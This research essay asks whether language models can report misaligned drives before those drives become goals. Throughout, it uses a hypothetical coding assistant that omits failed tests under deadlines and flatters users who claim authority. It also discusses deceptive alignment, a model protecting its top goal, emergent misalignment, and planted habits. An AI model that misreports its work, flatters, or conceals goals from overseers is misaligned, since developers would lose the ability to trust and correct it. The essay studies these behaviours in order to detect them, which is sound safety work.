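# Whether AI models can report misaligned drives before those drives become goals

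## What it means for a model to report a drive before it becomes a goal

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that produce text. They first learn to predict a very large body of writing, and developers then train them further to act as helpful assistants. A model's habits come from this training rather than from rules someone wrote down, and some are habits no developer wanted. AI safety researchers call a model misaligned when it tends to act against what its developers or users intend, and they want to find such tendencies while they are still small. One easy way to look is to ask the model about itself. It is unclear whether this works for a tendency that has not yet become a goal, partly because the model's answer can be wrong for several different reasons.

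Suppose a company runs a coding assistant with two bad habits. When a user mentions a deadline, the assistant leaves failed tests out of its summary. When a user claims authority ("I'm the lead architect here"), it praises the user's design regardless of its quality. When the user does neither, it lists every failed test and criticises freely. Training happened to reward short, clean summaries in one kind of conversation and warm agreement in another. The two habits are unconnected, and the assistant isn't pursuing a goal such as keeping users happy or getting code shipped.

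Each habit is a *drive*, which here means a learned disposition to behave in a certain way, whether or not the model represents it as something it wants. Both are *unconsolidated drives*, meaning that they affect behavior only in some contexts and aren't linked to a general goal the model plans with. An *explicit goal* is an outcome that the model represents and uses to choose among actions across contexts. The assistant would have one if more training led it to represent its users' approval as an outcome and choose actions by how much approval they would bring. It would still hide failed tests near a deadline, but it would also do things that neither habit covers, such as withholding bad news when there is no deadline.

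### Objectives inside a model and objectives inferred from conduct

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made a similar distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. This depends on the algorithm the system runs, so its behaviour alone cannot show whether it is an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search and has no objective.

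When training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, the model's *mesa-objective* is the objective it uses in its search. Its *behavioural objective* is the one an observer would infer from watching what it does. Every system has a behavioural objective, including systems that don't optimize for anything. An observer who saw the coding assistant only in the week before a release might conclude that it wants to look competent, but this would be a behavioural objective with no mesa-objective behind it. If asked whether it wants to look competent, the assistant could correctly and honestly answer "no" and still have left the failed tests out of its summary. Asking what it does near deadlines might reveal the habit.

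*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, which reward builds up gradually. For example, when a friend smiles, the brain's reward system responds, and the thoughts that led to the smile (deciding to meet the friend, telling the joke) have more influence in similar situations later. On this account, values are made of contextual drives, and the coding assistant has two small shards.

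Pope and Turner were writing about people, so applying their idea to neural networks requires evidence. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which Turner also worked on, provides some. The researchers studied a network that had learned to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right corner in others. For about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, the researchers tried to predict its choice from three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the point where the paths split. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The gain is modest, but it indicates that the situation helps determine which target the network pursues.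 The researchers also found eleven channels in the network that track the cheese's location, and they could often redirect the network by changing just one of its 32,768 activations.

So a network can represent a drive's target even when the drive depends on context and is not yet a general goal. The maze network shows this, though it has no language and could not report anything.

### Coherence, access and candour

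Three questions about a drive are easy to confuse. The first is whether it is *coherent*, meaning that it works as one goal across contexts. The second is whether the model has *access* to it, meaning that information about the drive can reach the process that writes the answer. The third is whether the model is *candid*, meaning willing to disclose what it has access to.

If the coding assistant first described has access and candour, it will say, when asked about its work, that it tends to leave out failed tests when a deadline is close. Only coherence is missing, so this is the best case for early detection. If the assistant instead has the explicit goal of winning approval and is candid but lacks access, it will sincerely but wrongly deny having that goal. If it has the goal and access to it but prefers to keep quiet, its denial could be word for word the same. A developer learns very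 little from the denial about which of these two assistants gave it, and the remedies differ, since training in honesty does not help a model that has no access to its goal.

Repeating the question helps somewhat. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, put 175 questions to each model 20 times and had another model sort the answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They chose short questions with one clear reading, and either high stakes or an obviously right answer, because a perfectly coherent model may also vary when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference. The score is the entropy

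$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, and $e^H$ gives the effective number of positions. Twenty identical stances give 1, and an even split between two gives 2. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. A model that the team had trained further on insecure code scored 0.89 in entropy, or roughly 2.4 positions per question. That model also lost 16 points on a test of school mathematics, so some of its inconsistency may be plain damage.

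This measures how consistent the answers are, which may not reflect the drive behind them. An assistant with one stable goal but no access to it could guess, and contradict itself from one sample to the next. The assistant with two unconnected habits and good access to them would give the same accurate description all 20 times.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and directions

Much of the evidence on self-report comes from models in which researchers planted a drive, and how they plant it affects what the model can report. A model's *weights* are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Its *activations* are numbers it computes anew for each piece of text.

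*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. To build the coding assistant, a researcher could fine-tune an ordinary model on a few thousand conversations in which summaries omit failed tests whenever a deadline comes up. Sometimes a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in many areas, which is called *emergent misalignment*.

Researchers can fine-tune a model by training an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. In LoRA, the common kind of adapter, each large weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the shorter side of $B$ and $A$ is 8, the adapter adds about 65,000 weights to the nearly 17 million in $W$.

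A *direction* is a vector in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept or a behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, computed one for capital letters by recording a Claude model's activations on a prompt in all caps and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. *Steering* means adding such a vector $v$ to the activations $h$ with strength $\alpha$, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$.

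*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where fine-tuned models act on conclusions that their training data only implied. In many of them, the LoRA adapter essentially added one constant vector, or direction, whatever the input. This held even for backdoors, where the behaviour is supposed to appear only after a particular cue. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to extract such a vector by comparing activations with and without the adapter over the last 20 token positions (a token is a word or piece of a word) and keeping the main axis of difference.

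### Where information about a drive can sit

The deadline habit could exist *only in the weights*. The weights would make the model leave out failed tests under a deadline, but if an engineer asks about the habit when no deadline is near, the model computes nothing related to it. The model produces its answer from its activations and cannot inspect its weights, so it will probably answer from what it has learned about coding assistants in general, which are supposed to report failed tests.

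The information could instead appear in the model's activations while the relevant context is present. Suppose a user mentions Friday's release and the activations change. If the model is questioned in the same conversation, its answer might reflect that change. It might equally reflect the doctored summary a few lines earlier, which any reader could compare with the test log.

The third possibility is that information about the habit is present *in the activations when the model is asked a neutral question*, with no deadline in the conversation. An ordinary self-report can draw on information inside the model only in this case. A constant vector of the kind Wang and colleagues describe would qualify because it is present on every input.

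There is good evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset often leaves information in this third place. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. The average difference in activations revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For instance, steering with the difference from a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice produced a pitch for high-growth stocks in response to a request for a joke. An AI agent given these traces identified the broad training objective more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

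When the researchers in the same paper mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, the traces mostly disappeared. They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. A drive that a model picks up during broad training, among millions of unrelated examples, may leave no such traces. If so, experiments with planted drives make self-report look easier than it would be for the drives that developers worry about.

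The model also may not be able to report a trace that a researcher can read, because the information in it may never affect the model's answer. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on recent experiments in this area, points out that models learn mostly from text by other authors, in which "I" refers to somebody else. Training therefore does little to teach them to treat their own internal states as relevant to a sentence that begins with "I".

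### Faithful, grounded and introspective reports

A *self-report* is what a model says about its own behaviour, preferences or internal states when asked. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a self-report *introspection* only if it is both faithful and grounded. A report is *faithful* if it matches the model's actual behaviour, and *grounded* if the same internal process that produces the behaviour also causes the report.

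Faithfulness is easier to measure. Atkinson and colleagues trained models to make choices for fictitious characters, for example between two washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. They estimated how heavily the model weighs each attribute from its choices, and asked the model for those weights in a separate conversation. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the estimated and reported weights.

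A report can be accurate without being grounded in what it describes. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer (the standard neural network design for language) because it learned to say so in training. The coding assistant might likewise admit to hiding failed tests because it has read complaints about other assistants doing so. One could test whether the admission is grounded by training the habit away and asking again. A grounded report would change, but one learned from those complaints would not. Grounding matters for early detection because a model can't have read about a drive that nobody has noticed yet.

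Researchers disagree about what introspection should require beyond accuracy. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that an accurate report be causally linked to the internal state. Their definition excludes a Gemini model's claim to have read its poem about elephants aloud several times. It includes a correct guess by a model in the same family that its sampling temperature (a setting for how random its output is) was low, which the model based on how predictable its own text had been. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require the model to report its state more accurately than a different model could from the same prompt and text. Lindsey requires that the causal link not run through the model's own output and that the model internally register its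 state before putting it into words, though he concedes that his experiments show this last part only indirectly.

If a habit has already spoiled a hundred summaries, a report that meets only the loosest definition can reveal it, but so can an outside reader with the test logs. The stricter definitions matter before any user has mentioned a deadline, when there is no spoiled summary to read. The evidence that models can make these stricter reports is thin. When Lindsey injected a concept into the activations of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the strongest models he tested, they noticed and named it about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength.

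### Why the timing matters

Suppose the assistant's two habits do merge into a goal of winning approval. That goal would give the assistant a reason to deny hidden test failures, since admitting to them would lose approval. Hubinger and colleagues describe an extreme version, *deceptive alignment*, in which a model pursues its training objective only as a means to a different objective. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also lists the incentive to deceive among the reasons misaligned goals are hard to detect.

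That paper is otherwise sceptical of the danger. It argues that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to the catastrophic cases described in the literature, and that current language models understand well why such goals would be mistakes. This is a fair point against the worst scenarios, but it is less reassuring about the coding assistant, which could explain why hiding failed tests is wrong and still hide them whenever it faced a deadline.

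Before the assistant's separate habits combine into a goal, it has no reason to conceal them. Asking about them is most useful in that period, provided the assistant already has access to them. Some researchers doubt that it would, because they think a model can report only what it already represents as a goal. If they are right, the assistant could not describe its drive until about the time it acquired a reason to lie about it.

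## Arguments for and against the view that only goals can be reported

The doubt about early self-reports rests on three premises:

1. A self-report is reliably accurate only if the process that writes it can reach something that carries the drive's content, meaning what the model does and when.
2. Before a drive consolidates, it exists only as conditional responses in the model's weights.
3. The reporting process cannot reach those responses outside the contexts that set them off.

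If all three hold, asking a candid model about itself turns up only drives that are already partly coherent.

Suppose an engineer asks the coding assistant, in a new conversation with no deadline, whether its summaries are ever incomplete. The deadline habit is inactive, so the model has to base its answer on something else. If the assistant instead had the goal of winning approval, that goal would be relevant to almost every conversation, including this one, so information about it could be present when the engineer asks. A drive that acts in many contexts but not all is an intermediate case, which is why the conclusion is about drives that are *partly* coherent.

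The argument assumes that models are candid, so the obstacle it describes is their lack of access to their own drives. It does not imply that models can report all their goals. The assistant might also notice its habit if the engineer happened to ask during a rushed release, but an engineer who knows to bring up deadlines has already done most of the work of finding the habit.

### Whether an accurate report needs access

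People often describe themselves correctly without access to what caused their behavior. The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly. A version with four different nightgowns and 378 people also showed the position effect.

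In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the average rate at which students gave the expected answer (here, "Tide"), from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them still remembered nearly all the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. But these reports didn't match the pairs' actual influence. For some words nobody reported an effect, and for another, 2.4 times as many students reported an effect as had actually been influenced.

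Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what. Their experiment with a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* makes this plausible. Some of the 152 readers got a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. Cutting the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Readers who had not seen it gave much the same answer when asked to predict its effect. If people give the same account of an experience whether or not they had it, the account probably comes from something they share, such as common sense about sad stories.

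On this theory, people correctly explain their own behavior when the real cause is one anybody would guess. The coding assistant would be right in the same way if it admitted to flattering people who claim authority, but based that admission only on what it had read about other chatbots that do so.

The premise survives because it concerns *reliable* accuracy. An assistant that answers from general knowledge will make the same admission whether or not it has the habit. What the engineer learns from an admission $R$ about a drive $D$ depends on the ratio

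$$\frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(R \mid \text{no } D)}.$$

If the assistant would admit to flattery 60% of the time whether or not it has the habit, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the engineer learns nothing from the admission. Researchers can measure this ratio in models by putting the same question to two copies, one with the habit and one without, but they can't do this with a shopper.

Some inferences are better than this. If the assistant knows that its developers rewarded short, clean summaries, it can infer that it probably leaves things out. But the information about the drive comes from the description of the training, and an outside reader with the same description could draw the same conclusion. The assistant's inference is therefore not a counterexample to the premise, and it gives the engineer little reason to ask the assistant in particular.

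Nisbett and Wilson list several limits of the human evidence. They mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about which influences would matter were no better than the participants'. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A word pair may have been only one of several things needed to produce "Tide", in which case a student who named a different cause could have been right. The studies also don't prove that people could never report such causes, for instance with coaching or if someone interrupted them while they were choosing. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to target.

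A more important limit for models is that the interviewers asked why a person had made one particular choice, whereas the engineer wants to know what the assistant tends to do. The assistant could report that it omits failed tests near deadlines without being able to explain why. An experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss, shows that people can likewise know what they think without knowing how they came to think it. Participants wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had a free choice, and their opinions moved towards the essays. They could state their new opinions, but they said they had held the same ones a week earlier. A model could similarly describe a drive accurately without indicating that training had only just produced it, and that description would be enough for early detection.

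### Whether the drive exists only as conditional responses

When a short, clean summary earns a reward, training adjusts whichever weights would make that summary more likely. The model uses many of the same weights in every other conversation, so the easiest adjustment may be partly general. For the coding assistant, it might be a slight preference for good news over bad, along with a stronger response that occurs only when there is a deadline.

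A simplified formula shows what is at stake. Write the change that training makes to the activations on an input $x$ as

$$\Delta h(x) = v + g(x)\,u.$$

Here $u$ is a direction that makes the model leave out failures, and $g(x)$ is close to 1 when $x$ mentions a deadline and close to 0 otherwise. The vector $v$ is the same for every input. If the drive exists only as a conditional response, $v$ is zero, and when an engineer asks a neutral question, the model's activations are almost the same as they would be without the habit. If $v$ is not zero, training affects the activations even on a neutral question, so there is something to report.

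Wang and colleagues found constant vectors, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues read traces. Both are evidence that $v$ is nonzero after narrow fine-tuning. The premise could still be true of drives that a model picks up during broad training, where such traces may be missing.

Even a large $v$ might contain too little of the drive's content. If $v$ amounts to a preference for good news, the assistant could truthfully say that it leans optimistic. The engineer would then know to look for missing bad news, but not that deadlines trigger the problem or that the assistant leaves out failed tests. Those details depend on $g$, which the weights determine and which has almost no effect when the question is neutral. So reports could still be vague even if the premise is false.

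A defender of the argument might answer that a drive with a general component is already partly coherent, so the conclusion stands. But if whatever makes a drive reportable also counts as coherence, no observation could contradict the conclusion. Researchers therefore need to judge how coherent a drive is from the model's behaviour before they question the model. If the assistant omits failed tests only under deadlines, and its behaviour is otherwise unchanged, the drive is unconsolidated even if $v$ is easy to detect. A general tendency to favour good news is also not an explicit goal.

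### Whether a model can reach a habit by imagining the case

Instead of a neutral question, the engineer could ask, "A user says the release is on Friday, and three tests have failed. What would your summary say?" With a deadline and failed tests in the conversation, the weights that produce the habit may respond as they would in real work. The assistant can then base its prediction on that response without inspecting its weights.

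Psychologists have tested something similar in people with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly a person sorts pictures and words into shared categories. Someone who sorts faster when White faces share a category with pleasant words than when Black faces do gets a score that favours White people. Many psychologists took these scores to reflect attitudes people are unaware of having. In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict their scores on five tests before taking them. Three tests compared White people with Asian, Black or Latino people, one compared celebrities with ordinary people, and one compared children with adults. Goedderz and Hahn (2024) give the main result in *Awareness and Calibration* as a median correlation of .65 between each person's five predictions and five scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions matched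 the pattern of the scores perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

The result has been replicated, but with a smaller effect. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, by Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, combined 17 replications that the original researchers ran or closely supervised and found a correlation of .56. The correlation was .61 in the laboratory and .37 online. A separate online replication by Morris and Kurdi, in *Awareness of implicit attitudes*, also found a considerably smaller effect than the original.

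Participants may have been guessing from common knowledge about prejudice, so Goedderz and Hahn repeated the procedure with baked goods, where there is less agreement about what people prefer. They asked 105 people in Cologne to predict how they would react to croissants, cake, crispbread and two other items compared with plain bread. The median correlation between predictions and scores was .59. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, a study of gender stereotypes, Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022) found that people's own predictions fitted their scores better than random other participants' predictions did. The equivalent test for a language model is whether it predicts its own conduct better than another model can.

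However, people also know which bread they like, and could have assumed that the test would agree. *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation* describes eight experiments, with 6,794 participants, in which that assumption would have given wrong predictions. The researchers introduced people to new targets and then shifted their implicit and stated evaluations of those targets in opposite directions. Predictions were now poor or worthless, and people often expected their implicit evaluations to move the wrong way. Andreychik and Bayha (2025), in *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, found contrary evidence. They exposed 204 people to a new stimulus subliminally, either 30 times or not at all, and only those with 30 exposures could predict their own reactions to it. The eight experiments should count for more, because this study is a single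 conference poster.

They are also closer to the case that worries developers, in which a new drive conflicts with what the system would say about itself. The coding assistant has a stated policy of reporting every failed test. If it predicts its own conduct from that policy, its predictions will be right in ordinary conversations and wrong under deadlines, when accurate ones would be useful.

Philosophers disagree about what successful predictions show. Jules Holroyd holds that people learn about their implicit attitudes by observing their own behaviour. *A Patchier Picture Still* replies that nobody can observe behaviour that hasn't happened yet. This seems to overlook that a person may have noticed similar reactions in the past. The reply is stronger for a language model, which normally has no memory of earlier conversations and so can't have watched itself leave out failed tests unless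 its training data included records of its conduct. In this respect, an accurate prediction from a model would be better evidence of access than the same prediction from a person.

Imagining the right case doesn't always help, either. Nisbett and Wilson recount the work of Latané and Darley, who found that people are less likely to help a stranger in distress when other bystanders are present. When Latané and Darley described these experiments in detail and asked people how they would act, alone or in company, everyone said that the presence of others would make no difference. Participants in the baked-goods study had an advantage, because the prediction screen showed the same pictures as the test, so they could look at a croissant and notice a reaction. Hearing about an emergency probably doesn't produce the hesitation that a person feels in one.

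If that explains the difference, the engineer should paste in a real test log and a real message about Friday's release and ask what the assistant would write, because a general question about deadlines is less like the situation that triggers the habit. The gap between a described situation and a real one may be smaller for a language model than for a bystander, since the model receives both as text.

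A model that reports one habit accurately might not report another accurately. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes a hypothetical model trained to count the places in a text where researchers have secretly duplicated its internal state. The model would probably become very good at this, but there is no clear reason to think it would improve at any other introspective task. By the same reasoning, an assistant that correctly predicts how it writes summaries under deadlines might be very bad at predicting how it treats lead architects.

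The main rejoinder is that somebody has to think of the right case before asking about it. Suppose the engineer can name 20 features that a conversation might have, such as a deadline, a claim of authority or a request in French. She needs 20 questions to cover the features singly, 190 to cover every pair, 1,140 to cover every set of three and more than a million to cover every combination. She would find the deadline habit quickly, but she could easily miss a habit that needs a deadline, a junior colleague and a particular programming language. Once she has thought of the right case, she can usually run the assistant on it and read the summary, which is better evidence than a prediction. Asking makes more sense when a trial would be dangerous or expensive, such as testing what the assistant would do with control of the payroll.

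The assistant could also propose cases itself, since a model that reasons at length can work through hundreds of imagined conversations and note where its answers change. It would presumably start with circumstances that seem relevant, as the engineer would. An article's position on a table seems irrelevant to its quality, and the people in the stocking study denied that position had affected their choice even after the interviewer suggested it. Imagined cases therefore weaken the premise most when the trigger is something people would expect to matter, and much less when the trigger is strange.

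### When there is no single goal to report

If the assistant can describe both of its habits, the engineer can fix them even though the answer names no goal. The three premises rule out early detection only if a useful report must describe something unified, but a list of local habits is often enough.

A list does have drawbacks. It might run to hundreds of entries, most of them harmless, and it won't show how the entries would combine if further training tied them together. But the list may be the only honest answer there is. Several goals would fit the assistant's conduct so far. It could be trying to win approval, or to end conversations quickly, or to avoid blame. More formally, if $\pi(c)$ is what the model does in context $c$, and $C$ is the set of contexts anyone has looked at, the objectives that fit are

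$$\{\,u : \pi(c) \text{ maximises } u(\cdot, c) \text{ for every } c \in C\,\}.$$

This set nearly always has many members, and only an explicit goal would single one out. The coding assistant has no explicit goal, so a report that it wants approval would be false.

This affects how researchers should score self-reports. If they infer a goal from the assistant's conduct and then ask whether it has that goal, an honest "no" will look like a lie or a lack of introspective access. Researchers who ask only about goals will also tend to find that models can report only goals, since the models have no opportunity to report anything else. Researchers would do better to ask the assistant what it does in a particular kind of situation and score its answer against its behaviour in that situation.

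Asking about reasons and purposes also encourages invented answers. Nisbett and Wilson observe that people answer fluently when asked why they acted as they did, whether or not they have access to the cause. Developers train assistants to give helpful answers, so the coding assistant might well produce a tidy purpose when asked for one.

Goedderz and Hahn distinguish *awareness* of one's reactions from *calibration*, which is knowing and being willing to say how strong they are. Their participants could tell which groups they were more biased against, but they tended to call their biases mild when similar scores for food would have been labelled "moderate" or "strong". A model trained to present itself well might show the same pattern. If so, it would be wiser to ask the model which of five conversations it would summarize least completely than to ask how dishonest its summaries are. It could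 rank the five accurately even if it avoided harsh words for all of them.

### Whether asking creates the goal

Another worry is that the question could give the model a goal it lacked. During a long task, a model will sometimes check why it is doing the task. It may be sorting product reviews into real and fake ones, for example, because the user wants to know whether the product is any good. The same skill could lead it to ask why it does what users want. Nothing in its training states the answer, because its aims are only implicit in its weights, but it has some reason to look for one, since misunderstanding an aim is a common way to fail at it. It might conclude, among other things, that it has many small goals in different contexts and ought to bring them under a larger one. If it then realises that goals compete for time and effort, and that a later change of mind would defeat whatever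 it now cares about most, it also has a reason to rank its goals and protect the top one.

An engineer who asks the assistant to sum up its habits might cause them to become a goal early. If the assistant answers, "I suppose I try to keep people happy with me," it falsely describes two unconnected habits as one aim, but it could then plan around that aim.

For this to produce an explicit goal, the sentence would have to influence later actions across contexts. In an ordinary chat its influence can't last long, because the weights stay fixed and the next conversation starts afresh. The risk is greater if the assistant keeps notes between sessions, if the developer later trains it on the transcript, or if a single agent session runs for days.

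There is little evidence either way. In 2025, users of GPT-4o described long conversations in which the model began to claim that it was conscious and wanted to survive. These anecdotes suggest that talking about a model's nature can change the goals it states, but the users had often steered the conversations, and none asked the model to list its habits.

In six experiments by Hahn and Gawronski, in *Facing one's implicit biases*, some participants predicted how they would respond to pictures of minority groups on implicit tests. These participants then expressed more explicit bias and were more willing to acknowledge being racially biased, though the results don't show that anyone went on to treat other people worse. Hahn and Gawronski interpret this as people admitting to bias they already had. The increase in explicit bias would also fit the view that making the predictions pulled people's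 stated attitudes towards their automatic ones. On both readings, the question changed what people said afterwards, so an engineer who interviews the same assistant twice in one conversation shouldn't treat the second answer as independent of the first.

Summing up could also do some good, since an assistant with a general commitment to honesty might notice that it hides failed tests and start reporting them. If capable agents will ask themselves about their goals anyway, it is better that they first do so in an interview that a developer can read. As a precaution, the engineer can ask about one kind of situation at a time, in separate conversations, and keep the answers out of the assistant's notes and training data. She loses little by not asking about its overall aim, since an assistant that has none could only answer with a guess or a denial.

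### What would count against each premise

1. **Accurate reports need access.** Researchers could take a model with a planted habit and remove from its activations, at the moment of the question, everything that distinguishes it from a copy without the habit. If its reports still showed whether it had the habit, across many different habits, the premise would be in trouble. Most people would sooner suspect that the removal was incomplete, which is a sign of how secure this premise is.

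2. **Unconsolidated drives exist only as conditional responses.** The observation to look for is a model whose habit appears only with its trigger, and whose training included plenty of ordinary data, but whose activations still carry information about the habit when someone asks a neutral question. Reading that information from outside would refute the premise. It would matter for self-report only if removing the information also changed the model's answer.

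3. **Those responses are out of reach outside their contexts.** It would count against this if a model correctly predicted what it would do in imagined cases, a copy without the habit made different predictions, and the first model's predictions changed once researchers had trained the habit away. A strange trigger makes the best test, such as summaries that omit failed tests only when the user's message has an odd number of words, because general knowledge can't supply the answer. If the model named such a trigger in reply to an open question, with no case to imagine, at least one of the last two premises would have to be false, though the answer alone wouldn't reveal which.

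The conclusion would be false if a model accurately listed its habits while tests of its conduct in other contexts still found no change, even if nobody knew which premise was wrong.

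## Experiments that ask fine-tuned models about their own conduct

Researchers can test self-report by fine-tuning a model on examples that show a habit but never describe it, such as thousands of coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then open a new conversation that includes none of the examples and ask something like "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The training data contained neither this question nor its answer, so the model cannot repeat a sentence it learned and has to infer a description of the habit from the examples. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning* because the evidence for the answer isn't in the conversation.

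Jan Betley and colleagues began this line of work in 2025. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), one of their models, trained on examples of insecure code, could state, "The code I write is insecure." Later papers repeated the experiments and extended them to models whose bad behaviour had spread far beyond the training examples. On the whole, these papers find that models often name a narrow habit correctly but are much less reliable at reporting whether they are harmful in general.

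### Narrow habits

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, by Matthew Bozoukov and colleagues, covers three kinds of habit. The researchers trained one model to prefer gambles to sure payments and another to write code with security holes. They trained others to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get an unsuspecting user to say a secret word without using the word itself. The secret word was "ring" or "spring".

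The questions were short. The gambling model had to say whether it preferred risk or safety, or rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100. The game-playing models had to pick their word from a list of ten, define it, or name a film with the word in its title.

The smallest adapter in the study had rank 1 and changed only one layer. At rank 1, the thin matrices $B$ and $A$ shrink to a column $b$ and a row $a$, and the layer turns an input $x$ into

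$$Wx + 256\,(a \cdot x)\,b,$$

where 256 is a scaling constant. Whatever the input, this adapter can only add more or less of a single vector $b$. With the adapter in the best layer for each habit, the models still described themselves correctly in 100% of answers about risk, 85% about insecure code, 66% about "ring" and 56% about "spring". Much larger adapters in every layer did about as well on risk and code and slightly better on the word game, at 72% and 68%.

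The researchers then replaced the adapter with one constant steering vector. In one version, they trained the vector only to make the completions in the training data more likely, without using any description of the habit. The steered model called its code insecure in 87% of answers and scored 66% and 61% on the word game. This is some evidence that the reports are grounded as well as faithful, since a vector fitted to the conduct also produces the description. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that the mechanism may be related to the one in Lindsey's experiments, where models sometimes named a concept he had injected into their activations.

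Another possible explanation is that the vector makes the idea of risk more prominent, so the model answers "risk" whenever a question offers that word, even if the question is about somebody else. Several of the questions ask for a single word and supply "risk" as an option. One control would be to ask the same model whether another assistant writes secure code. If it called that code insecure too, the vector would be biasing its choice of words rather than giving it knowledge of itself.

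The result most relevant to early detection is that the two habits had almost nothing in common inside the model. The researchers trained one copy of a model on risky choices and another on insecure code, then compared the resulting vectors. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was between −0.27 and 0.19. When the researchers removed the part of the risk vectors that pointed along the code vectors, at least 92% of the answers about risk were still correct. When they steered with the vector for the wrong habit, only 10 to 22% of the answers described the habit they asked about.

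This suggests that a model can report individual local drives even when no broader goal connects them. No familiar general goal would give a model a drive to get people to say "ring", yet the models could often name the word. If so, an engineer could learn about the missing test failures from the coding assistant even if they had nothing to do with its flattery. She would have to ask about both, because she would learn nothing about one habit from an honest answer about the other.

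The task in these experiments was easier than hers because each model had only one planted habit, and that habit had no trigger beyond the general kind of task. A constant vector, present in every conversation including the interview, could therefore encode the habit. In terms of the earlier formula, these models had a large $v$, so their success is only weak evidence that a model could report a drive that depends mostly on $g(x)$.

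### Harm that spreads beyond the training examples

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also cause emergent misalignment. The model may express a desire to harm humans or take over the world, although the code mentions neither. Researchers have produced the same effect with wrong answers to trivia questions and with bad advice on medicine, finance and other subjects. They can then ask the resulting model, which is harmful on many topics, about its character in general.

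Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, studied misalignment and realignment in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano). To misalign the models, they trained one set on 800 wrong trivia answers and another on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to realign each model with correct answers to the same questions or secure code for the same tasks.

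To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave each model 320 provocative prompts, such as a request for advice on forging a diploma. They collected ten answers to each, had GPT-4.1 rate them, and kept only the worst. They also asked each model to assess itself in four ways. It had to choose between "harmless" and "harmful", give a number from 0 to 10, and rate statements about itself. Fourth, they told it that harmless agents answer in French and harmful agents in German, and recorded which language it used.

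Both measures below run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), averaged over the three sizes.

| Training | Harmfulness (worst of ten answers) | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The models rated themselves as more harmful after misalignment and less harmful after realignment. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between these self-ratings and harmfulness was 0.79, which Vaugrante and colleagues take as evidence that self-reports could help monitor a model's safety.

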